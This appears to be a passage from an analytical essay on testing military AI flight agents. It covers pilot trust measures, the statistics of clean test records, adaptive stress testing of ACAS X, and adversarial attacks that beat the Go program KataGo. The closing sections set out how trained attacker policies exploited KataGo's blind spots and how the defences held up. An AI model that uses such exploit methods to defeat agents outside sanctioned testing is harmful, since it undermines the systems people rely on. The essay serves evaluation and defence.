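*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, sorts measures of trust into what people report, how their bodies react and what they do. People report their trust in questionnaires, such as a 12-item checklist completed after a task. Since 2023, a Pentagon centre for measuring calibrated trust has been developing standards for such tests. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues) describes a survey designed for AI weapons as part of that work, which collected data from more than 80 soldiers.

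A pilot can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so ACE's researchers also looked for measures that work in flight. In Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, Javorsek said a major one was time per disengagement, which is how long the pilot leaves the agent in control before taking over. It is modelled on the miles per disengagement that self-driving car developers report.

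This number rises when the agent improves, but also when the pilot stops checking it. It can fall in a harder scenario even if the pilot's trust has not changed, because the pilot has more reasons to step in. It also depends on the pilot's job. The pilots in the X-62A dogfights never used the safety switch, but they would have had no reason to use it if the agent was flying safely while losing the fight.

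The researchers also tracked where pilots pointed their heads and eyes, to compare the time they spent looking outside to check on the agent with the time they spent on their other task, managing the wider battle. A pilot who rarely looks up presumably trusts the agent, but pilots may also look up because the opponent is close. Mental workload has the same weakness as a measure of trust. In the master's thesis *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to find how much workload depends on the aircraft's relative positions and the distance between them.

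Heart rate is probably the least useful measure. Ranes and colleagues left physiological data out of their analysis of trust because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) found that pilots' heart rates changed by a statistically significant amount around when they learned whether a system had been right, but the average difference was only about 0.02 on a logarithmic scale on which readings typically varied by 0.28. The simulator's metal shell also blocked much of the wireless data.

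### The University of Iowa flights

For ACE, the University of Iowa flew two-seat L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out the agent's commands, so the agent seemed to be flying to the pilot in the back. This let researchers study trust in real flight before any agent could fly a fighter. It may also have made the agent easier to trust, since the safety pilot could ignore a dangerous command.

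In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues had nine pilots monitor an agent in nine live dogfight scenarios while also managing a mission. The team measured how often pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it and how hard they were working, and used standard questionnaires to validate these measures. They left for future work whether the pilots' trust was appropriate, too high or too low. The study is therefore evidence that researchers can track trust during a real flight, but it doesn't show whether that trust follows the agent's reliability.

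Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reported that SoarTech had measured and modelled pilots' trust and would next compare it with what the agent could do. In January 2023, DARPA used simulators to test how well pilots and agents were aligned, and it planned trust-calibration flights on the X-62A for later that year.

One way to calibrate trust is to tell the pilot how good the agent is. SoarTech built a virtual-reality display that showed whether the agent was attacking or defending, and its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Pilots found the first indicator useful. The second was hard to compute, and Taylor notes that it is useful only if it is reliable. SoarTech planned to have an independent assessor estimate the agent's chances from its past performance in similar situations. When the agent moves to a harder scenario, there may be no similar situations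 to draw on, so the estimate would be least reliable at the stage where testers most needed to know whether pilots' trust was justified.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tried guiding pilots' attention instead. During live combat manoeuvres, a simulated agent appeared to fly the aircraft while participants did other tasks related to the fight. They did these tasks with and without a system that helped them divide their attention between the agent and the tasks. With the system on, overall task performance and trust rose, and workload fell.

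This result shows that trust rose, but not that it matched the agent's reliability better. The rise was an improvement if the pilots had trusted the agent too little, but it made the problem worse if they had already trusted it too much. In that case, better scores on the other tasks could mean that they were watching the agent less. The system might also have helped pilots match their trust to the agent's reliability by directing their eyes to it at the right moments. To find out, researchers would need to use good agents in some fights and poor ones in others, then check whether the system increased the difference in pilots' trust between the two.

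### Pilots supervising faulty drones

*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues, varied drones' reliability to test whether one faulty drone would make pilots distrust the reliable drones flying with it. According to Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, 13 experienced fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator, supervising four drones in each. All four drones worked properly in two of the scenarios. In the other four, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself, according to Mator and Piper in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. Each pilot judged 24 drones, four of them faulty, and ended each scenario by choosing one drone to strike a ground target.

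The faulty drone increased pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. This suggests that experienced pilots can judge each drone separately. But with only 13 pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers needed to repeat the study.

If a pilot had not reported the error within 20 seconds, an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. The study therefore tested how pilots respond to a fault they know about, but a gate also depends on whether they notice the fault themselves.

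Pilots' trust in the other drones also didn't depend significantly on whether all four were the same type or a mix of two types. That is reasonable if the fault is a mechanical problem in one aircraft. But drones running the same agent share its software, so an error by one can be evidence about all of them. Pilots who kept trusting the other three might then be trusting them too much, although the same behaviour looks like good judgement in this study.

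Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulation company CAE, found that trust followed the accuracy of recommendations when the differences in accuracy were large. They had 28 people, half of them military pilots, fly four missions in an F-16 simulator with four drones. The drones' combined sensor data produced a confidence score for each of five possible targets, and participants had to decide which were decoys. After each decision, they saw whether it was correct. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions with good or initially good recommendations, and 2.37 in the two with bad or initially bad ones.

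Scielzo and Lin describe one mission in which the system's first three recommendations were good and the last two were bad. Trust did not differ significantly from trust in the mission where all five were good. This finding needs checking because the paper's table of conditions gives a different accuracy pattern for this mission than the text does. If the text is right, early successes maintained trust in the system after it started to fail.

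### What aviators said and what they did

Ranes and colleagues tested whether stated trust predicts behaviour. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging nearly 2,200 flight hours, each completed four five-minute trials on a computer. In each trial they had to simultaneously track a target, manage resources, handle communications and monitor systems. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. They rated their general trust in technology before the trials and their trust in the automation after each one.

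Neither rating predicted how long aviators left the automation on. The p-values were all above 0.48, and a link usually counts as significant only below 0.05. The task mattered more. Aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When the program prompted them to use automation, they were more likely to agree if they were busy. Each 10% increase in use went with about one extra point in task score.

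Aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability, although the less reliable version failed three times as often. Their trust may still have been well calibrated, because by Taylor's definitions an aviator who would manage only 60% alone while handling four tasks should use the automation at either level. The trials may also have been too short for aviators to notice the difference, and a sample of 17 could be too small to show a modest effect. Still, together with CAE's results, the study suggests that pilots detect large differences in reliability more readily than small ones. They might not notice the difference between an agent that makes a dangerous mistake in 1% of fights and one that does so in 3%.

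Aviators who trusted technology more in general also gave the automation higher trust ratings afterwards. If DARPA's gate relied on such ratings, an agent's progress could depend partly on which pilots the testers asked.

### Whether a run of successes can raise trust too far

None of these experiments had pilots watch an agent pass one rung after another, so the evidence is indirect. CAE's result is the closest, because a good start seemed to keep trust high after the system got worse. But trust appeared to reset at the start of each mission. Scielzo and Lin suspect this was because the system was so inconsistent, and that trust carries over more when a system is consistently good or bad. A scenario ladder produces that kind of consistent record, since an agent reaches a new rung only after succeeding on the last.

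In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a briefing given after leaving DARPA, Javorsek (2022) argues for building trust in steps. Carmakers release driver-assistance features one at a time, which Javorsek says "verifies performance while building trust". But drivers come to trust a feature on the same kinds of road where they will keep using it, whereas in DARPA's plan, success in simple fights was the reason to try an agent in different ones.

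In the same briefing, Javorsek explains why that is risky by comparing flight tests of the P-38, a Second World War fighter, with those of the F-35. Gradual build-up works on the P-38 because its separate systems behave predictably, but Javorsek calls it "tricky" on the F-35, where the systems affect one another. A trained neural network is probably closer to the F-35, since a small change in its inputs can cause a large change in its behavior. If so, five successes are weaker evidence about the sixth, harder scenario than they would be for a simpler machine, but they may make the pilots just as confident.

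People do trust agents with far more than they have seen them handle. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall, for example, trusted the X-62A's agent with weapons after one flight. But Kendall was a passenger, not an evaluation pilot, so this doesn't show that experts would do the same.

Testers could check whether pilots' trust follows the agent's reliability by asking pilots, before each harder scenario, to estimate how many fights the agent will win from each starting position, then comparing the estimates with the results. If pilots who had seen an agent win 90 of 100 fights with perfect information predicted 85 wins with real sensors, and it won 50, their confidence would be a poor basis for deciding when to move to real sensors. Accurate predictions over several scenarios would be good evidence that pilots' confidence is a sound basis for deciding when to move to a harder one.

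### What expert pilots notice

There are still good reasons to keep pilots involved. On the X-62A, they noticed that an agent was closing too aggressively, which might not have been apparent from its win rate alone. Pilots can also explain what makes a system trustworthy. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) used test pilots' views to identify which qualities led them to trust software that takes control when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

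Expertise doesn't necessarily make people sceptical, though. In CAE's study, the pilots scored higher than the non-pilots on general trust in technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

Pilots' doubts are more useful to testers than their confidence. If a pilot says that an agent closes too fast, engineers can check its speed in the flight data and fix the problem. Hearing only that the agent seems trustworthy gives them nothing specific to check, and the pilot may never have seen the situation in which it fails. DARPA's gate would be safer if pilots could hold an agent back but could not advance it on their confidence alone.

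## What a run of passed tests can show statistically

Testers can calculate how much evidence a run of passes provides, so they don't have to rely on pilots' confidence. The calculation is short, but tests of combat agents often violate its assumptions.

### The failure rate that a clean record still allows

Suppose an agent fails a fraction $f$ of its trials in the long run. The chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-f)^n$. An agent that fails one trial in ten passes five in a row 59% of the time, so five passes can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate only if an agent that bad would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting $(1-f)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains possible:

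$$f_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives this formula for robot tests, which often have only a few dozen trials. The shortcut $3/n$ works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for about 30 or more trials.

| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
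| 27 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Falco's 5–0 win over a human pilot therefore supports only a win rate above 55%. If the X-62A's agent succeeded in every intercept it attempted, its 27 successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 10.5%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the tester decides in advance to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,700 trials.

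These figures are limits rather than estimates. Falco might have beaten that pilot 95 times in 100, but five fights are too few to show it. The 95% confidence means that if an agent's failure rate is above the limit, a tester who uses this rule will wrongly clear it at most one time in 20. Calculating the probability that a particular agent is safe also requires some belief about the agent before the test.

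### Passing a gate by luck

A gate usually allows some failures. Suppose an agent must win at least 75 of 100 fights, and its true win rate is 70%. It should fail, but it passes about 16% of the time. If the developer can run the test ten times, the agent passes at least once about 83% of the time.

Raising the pass mark helps, but it also stops more good agents. Running more fights reduces both errors:

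| Gate | 70% agent passes at first attempt | 70% agent passes within ten attempts | 80% agent passes at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 wins in 100 | 16% | 83% | 91% |
| 78 wins in 100 | 5% | 39% | 74% |
| 82 wins in 100 | 0.5% | 4% | 36% |
| 122 wins in 160 | 5% | 39% | 90% |

Several gates in a row offer good protection if each allows one attempt, but the number of attempts can matter more than the number of gates. If each gate requires at least 75 successes in 100 trials, an agent that succeeds in 70% of trials has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing five gates with one attempt at each. With up to ten attempts at each gate, its chance of passing all five is about 40%.

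Developers rarely submit the same agent ten times, but they often train many versions and pick the best. If 20 versions all have a true win rate of 70%, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass the first gate, and the top score will typically be about 78. In a new test, the top-scoring version would win only about 70, though the developer may believe it is better than the rest.

### Fixed sizes, sequential tests and a fresh examination

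The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance and run them once. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* why a tester who does this can't add trials when the result is close. Testers tend to add trials after a disappointing result and stop after a good one, which gives a weak agent extra chances to pass by luck and leaves lucky passes unchecked.

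*Physical AI* calculates that a test with a fixed number of trials needs about 356 trials of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Running that many trials is easy in simulation but not feasible for most flight programmes.

A sequential test lets the tester check results during testing. In Snyder and colleagues' version, which compares two robot controllers, the tester first sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring a winner. After each pair of trials, the tester either declares one controller better or runs another pair. Each check requires stronger evidence than a single test would, to compensate for the repeated checks. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum, the test ends without a winner. The method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. The same principle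 applies to a gate, which compares an agent with a pass mark rather than with another agent.

Testers can reduce the number of trials further by scoring how well each one went. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites a comparison that needed 80 pass/fail trials but only 18 with a continuous score. In a dogfight, the score could be the damage each aircraft took. But testers can learn little from an average score or a win rate about rare disasters such as hitting a wingman.

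Neither method helps if the developer keeps revising the agent and trying again, so the decision should rest on a fresh final examination. The tester freezes one version of the agent, sets the size of the test in advance, and draws scenarios the developer has not seen. If the agent fails and the developer revises it, the next examination needs new scenarios and a stricter standard. For example, to keep the total risk of a lucky pass at 5% over ten attempts, the tester can allow 0.5% at each. That raises the pass mark in the table above from 78 to 82, so a good agent may need several attempts to pass.

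### When trials are not alike

The standard assumption, which Snyder and colleagues spell out, is that testers draw each trial's conditions independently from the same range. That range must also match the conditions in which the agent will operate, or the result applies only to the test.

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 simulated fights, 30 of them with jamming. Its overall failure rate in that mix is below 0.1%, but the 30 passes with jamming are consistent with a failure rate as high as 9.5% in such fights. If the enemy jams every fight, the 9.5% limit applies. Testers can't settle which figure to use by finding out how often jamming occurs in war, because the enemy will use it more if it works.

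Falco's five fights also each used a different manoeuvre scenario, according to Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. The 55% limit still holds for the average over the five scenarios, but Falco fought only once in each, and a single win is compatible with losing 95% of the time in that scenario. All five fights were against the same pilot, so they show little about how Falco would do against others.

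*Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be linked through a shared set-up, a shared operator or continuous running. The X-62A's agent made its 27 intercepts over eight flights. If the weather and the sensor's condition made all the intercepts on each flight succeed or fail together, the record would amount to eight trials, and the limit would rise from 10.5% to 31%. The links were probably weaker than that, so the right figure lies between the two.

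In simulation, testers can make the same mistake on a much larger scale. If an agent and its opponent always respond identically to identical inputs, repeating a fight from the same start adds no new information. A batch of 3,000 fights from 50 starting positions would then contain only 50 different trials. If the agent passed them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%, not 0.1%.

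### When the agent changes between trials

The calculation also assumes that the system being tested stays the same throughout. The War Zone reports that the team in the X-62A dogfight programme reprogrammed the agents nearly every day. If each flight had tested a different version, 21 successful flights would have given each version only one success.

Testers can't simply add the earlier flights to the later ones, even though the team was presumably making the agents better. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how serious that fault may be. To be confident that the corrected program is even as reliable as the old one, testers have to run it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the correction.

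Engineers have models that predict a program's reliability from its history of failures and repairs. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Most of these models assume that every repair works.

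Retraining a neural network breaks that assumption more easily than a repair to ordinary code does. A programmer may be able to show that a corrected line affects only one function. Retraining can adjust every number in the network, so an agent that has learned to close more slowly on its target may also have changed how it defends. Testers can rerun old scenarios to look for such side effects, but they will miss any that appear only in other situations. The amount of retesting needed depends on how well engineers can confine the effects of a change. A small change to a display that the agent never uses, for example, shouldn't require 3,000 new fights.

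### Very high reliability

The number of trials needed grows as the acceptable failure rate shrinks, and for some systems it becomes impractical. Regulators and engineers often require critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. The amount of time a fleet spends flying helps justify this strict limit. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

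Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for about ten billion hours between failures on average, so a single copy would take about 1.14 million years to produce one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a firm conclusion.

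The two NASA researchers also examined ways to shorten the test. Modelling how a program's reliability improves as faults are repaired didn't help. For one experimental program, the model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Having several separately written programs vote on each decision didn't solve the problem either, because voting works only if the programs rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than chance would explain. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Three combat agents that vote on a manoeuvre could all go wrong in the same confusing fight.

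Cheap computing has weakened Butler and Finelli's argument that faster testing has little to offer. They reasoned that real-time software usually needs most of its computer's capacity just to keep up. If a developer ran 10,000 simulations at once, each 1,000 times faster than real time, they would cover ten billion hours in about six weeks. The developer would then have to show that the simulated failures match the real ones at a rate of one in billions, and no feasible number of flights could show that.

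Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a program is to keep working after a clean test. If the tester starts with no opinion about the program, their answer is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

where $t_0$ is the number of hours the program has run without failing. An agent that has flown 100 hours without a dangerous error has a 91% chance of lasting another 10 hours, and a 50% chance of lasting another 100. To have even odds of a billion more hours, it would need a billion clean hours first.

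*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied the clean-record calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Showing that the cars are 20% safer would take much more driving, because it requires telling two small rates apart. The cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the improvement, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance.

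Test driving can still establish how often cars crash, though not how often they kill people. The same study found that the 100 cars could show a crash rate no worse than human drivers' by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take about a month.

A few hundred fights are enough to measure a combat agent's win rate, and nobody needs an agent that loses only once in a billion fights. Littlewood and Strigini point out that militaries often accept lower safety standards than civil operators, because simpler and safer designs may leave crews more exposed to the enemy. But some failures, such as firing at a friendly aircraft or an airliner, have to be rare even in war. If commanders would tolerate such a failure on no more than one flight in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 flights without one, each offering a realistic opportunity for the mistake. A high win rate doesn't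 show that the agent avoids this mistake, because it may never have met an airliner in the fights it won.

### Getting by with fewer live trials

Few people propose relying on live trials alone. Simulation, earlier evidence and importance sampling can all reduce the number of live trials needed, but each depends on conditions that are hard to meet in combat.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. They run the real trials in simulation too, under matching conditions, and use the differences to correct the simulated average:

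$$\text{estimate} = \text{average of all simulated scores} + \text{average of (real} - \text{simulated) in matched trials}$$

Suppose an agent wins 90% of 1,000 simulated fights. The team then flies 20 real fights and simulates the same 20. The agent wins 18 of them in simulation but only 14 in the air, a difference of 20 percentage points, so the team lowers its estimate of the real win rate from 90% to 70%. The method also calculates a range around the estimate that allows for the limited size of both samples. It doesn't need an accurate simulator, but the team has to choose the real trials at random from the same conditions as the simulated ones, which is difficult because flight safety rules exclude some of those conditions.

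In tests on robot manipulation, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by only 20–25%. More simulations narrow the range, but *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that it can't shrink below a floor that depends on how much the gap between real and simulated results varies. For rare failures, the gain can disappear. If an agent passes 20 real flights and the simulator correctly predicts all 20, the agent may still pass in simulation but fail in reality under up to 13.9% of conditions, which is the same limit that the 20 flights give alone. Even a million simulations without a failure can't lower this limit unless the team has other reasons to trust the simulator.

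In one version of Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, earlier evidence counts as extra hours without failure. If a tester judges that the record of a similar agent is worth 900 hours, 100 clean hours with the new agent bring the total to 1,000, and the agent has even odds of lasting another 1,000 hours. Nine tenths of that total comes from the tester's judgement. Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, so another tester could reasonably count the old record as 50 hours. They also calculated that a tester who wants even odds of a million more hours after a 1,000-hour test essentially has to hold that belief before the test starts. Earlier evidence is more persuasive when it concerns something that stays the same, such as an airframe whose behaviour engineers have measured for decades.

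Importance sampling makes rare failures common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. Engineers already use it to test self-driving cars and systems that prevent aircraft collisions. If $p(x)$ is the chance of meeting condition $x$ in real operations and $q(x)$ is its chance in the simulation, the estimated failure rate over $n$ trials is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failed trials}} \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

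Suppose one fight in 1,000 includes a long gap in sensor data, and the agent loses control in a fifth of those fights and in no others. Its true failure rate is one in 5,000, so 10,000 ordinary simulations would produce about two failures. If the team instead puts a long gap in half of the 10,000 fights, it will see about 1,000 failures. Each counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure, so together they count as about two. The estimated rate is still one in 5,000, but it is far more precise because it is based on 1,000 failures.

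The precision can mislead if $p(x)$ is wrong. If long gaps really occur in one fight in 100, the failure rate is ten times higher than the estimate, however many simulations the team runs. Badithela and colleagues give this as a reason real trials remain the standard even for self-driving cars. The problem is worse in combat because an enemy, unlike traffic, would try to cause the gaps.

The simulations also have to include every kind of condition in which the agent fails. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can go wrong when they miss some. If the agent also loses control when two opponents cross in front of it, and the team never simulates that, the estimate leaves those failures out and may look no less precise. Even when the simulations cover everything, a few failures with very large weights can dominate the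 result, making the estimate's error hard to judge. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers a way to put guaranteed limits on the error after a finite number of simulations. But the team still has to know roughly which conditions make an agent fail before it can concentrate its simulations on them, and a ladder passed without a failure doesn't show which conditions those are.

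## Searching for failures the ladder does not contain

A scenario ladder contains the situations its designers thought of, and an enemy will look for others. Testers can look for some of these first by having a second program search for scenarios in which the agent fails. The search also gives testers a rough idea of which conditions cause failures, which they need for importance sampling.

### How adaptive stress testing works

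Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) set out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, runs the tested system in a simulator. A second program controls the things that chance would normally decide, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors or another pilot's moves. It learns by reinforcement learning. At each time step it picks a disturbance and the simulator moves forward. Its total reward for the run is

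$$G=\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation at that step, and $p$ is how likely the disturbance is in that situation. $R_E$ is a fixed bonus for a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failure, for example the shortest distance between two aircraft. Because $d$ distinguishes near misses from wide ones, the program can improve before it has found any failure.

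The logarithms steer the program toward likely failures, because adding the logarithms of several chances is equivalent to multiplying them. Without the logarithms, the program could fill its results with failures that no system could prevent, such as a crash with an oncoming car that swerves across the road at the last moment.

Suppose a drone loses control in two runs, one after five freak gusts in a row, each with a 1 in 100 chance, and the other after three missed detections in a row, each with a 1 in 5 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances add up to −23.0 for the gusts and −4.8 for the missed detections. Both runs receive the same bonus, so if they are otherwise alike, the program settles on the missed detections, which are 80 million times as likely.

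The program can work without access to the tested system's internals. Lee and colleagues received their system as compiled software that hid its workings, so their program chose only the seeds, the numbers from which the simulator generates its random events. Because the same seeds always produce the same run, the program could return to a promising moment and try a different continuation, and engineers could replay any failure. This approach would suit a military testing an agent whose developer won't share the code.

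### Near collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace TCAS, the system airliners had carried since the 1990s. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The simulated sensors made no errors, and the simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time.

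The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft, and from 25 of 100 with three. Ordinary random simulation found none in the two-aircraft situations with the same computing time. The 18% is the search's success rate, so it is a poor guide to how often ACAS X fails. In a separate set of about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

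Several of the failures had the same cause. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, the aircraft received conflicting messages from each other, all three were given the same vertical instruction, and they kept closing without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

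The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program for finding cases in which only one of them failed. Each search used 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of 27,000 runs, and those 28 came from 10 starting situations. When the team reversed the search, TCAS alone failed in 39 of 27,000 runs, and those 39 came from 22 starting situations. Runs from the same start tend to be alike, so it is fairer to compare the number of starting situations than the number of runs.

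Testers of combat agents could use this version of the method after every retraining to search for fights that the old agent survives and the new one doesn't. This search could catch side effects that rerunning the old scenarios would miss.

The preference for likely failures is harder to apply to combat. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how researchers modeled the way aircraft behave near each other, using nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Nobody has such a record for a future enemy, who would in any case repeat an unlikely move once it had worked. Testers could still favor likely weather and sensor faults, but let the opponent do anything its aircraft can physically do.

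### Finding where success turns into failure

Testers can search for the boundary between success and failure to learn how close the agent's normal operations are to it, which a list of failures doesn't show. Suppose an agent wins a certain fight when its sensor data arrives immediately and loses when the data is 0.64 seconds late. The tester tries 0.32 seconds. If the agent wins, the boundary is above that, so the next test is at 0.48. Six fights locate the boundary to within a hundredth of a second, whereas trying every hundredth in between would take 63.

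If results vary from fight to fight, each step needs a batch of fights, and the boundary is the delay at which the win rate drops below a chosen level. With two settings, such as delay and starting distance, the boundary is a curve. Testing every combination of 64 delays and 64 distances takes 4,096 scenarios, but repeatedly halving the range of delays at each distance takes only 384. Adding more settings increases the number of scenarios this method avoids, but also the number it requires.

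Boundary tests are mainly useful for pinpointing where a known hazard begins, and finding unknown hazards takes a different kind of search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) makes this distinction using ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles.

Halving also assumes that there is only one boundary. An agent might win with delays of 0.1 and 0.3 seconds but lose at 0.2 because of how it times its control movements, and the search could easily miss that failure. One remedy is to collect many different situations in which the agent fails, instead of following a single boundary. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), does this for already trained teams of agents, and it is fast because it doesn't have to train an opponent.

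### The weak players that beat KataGo

An enemy can also study one agent and learn to exploit its habits. Researchers imitate this by freezing an agent and training an opponent against it alone. The best-known experiments attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), the attacking program could query KataGo's move in any position but could not read KataGo's network. It trained on its own curriculum, starting against early versions of KataGo and moving to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

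The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting KataGo to end the game while behind on points. After the team added a rule that prevented this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new match.

So the team trained a second attacker against the protected version. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped it, but not enough:

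| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

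The attacker played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it. A tester who ordered opponents by strength would have placed it near the bottom of the ladder or left it out, since KataGo was already known to beat players of that standard. People had been using KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

One member of the team, an expert player, learned the exploit by studying the attacker's games, then used it without any help from software to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same player also used it to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program.

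### Defences that stopped the last attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the second attacker won none of 50 games against the new version. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against protected versions, and it won 47% of 400 games with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was the KataGo developers' own continued training on ring positions. For the second, the team alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the old design was the cause of the weakness. In all the results below, the defender examined 65,536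 positions per move. One of these results comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defender | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Program with a transformer network | 78% |

The May 2024 version did worse than its predecessor despite five more months of training on such positions. The team used a different attacker each time, so the drop doesn't mean the training harmed it. The results show that a defender's score can depend heavily on which attacker the tester has.

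The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained separately against the nine-round version, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work.

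The experiments tested no KataGo version newer than May 2024, so they can't show how later versions would perform. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but switching to a transformer did not by itself remove the weakness in 2024.

### Whether the same could happen in air combat

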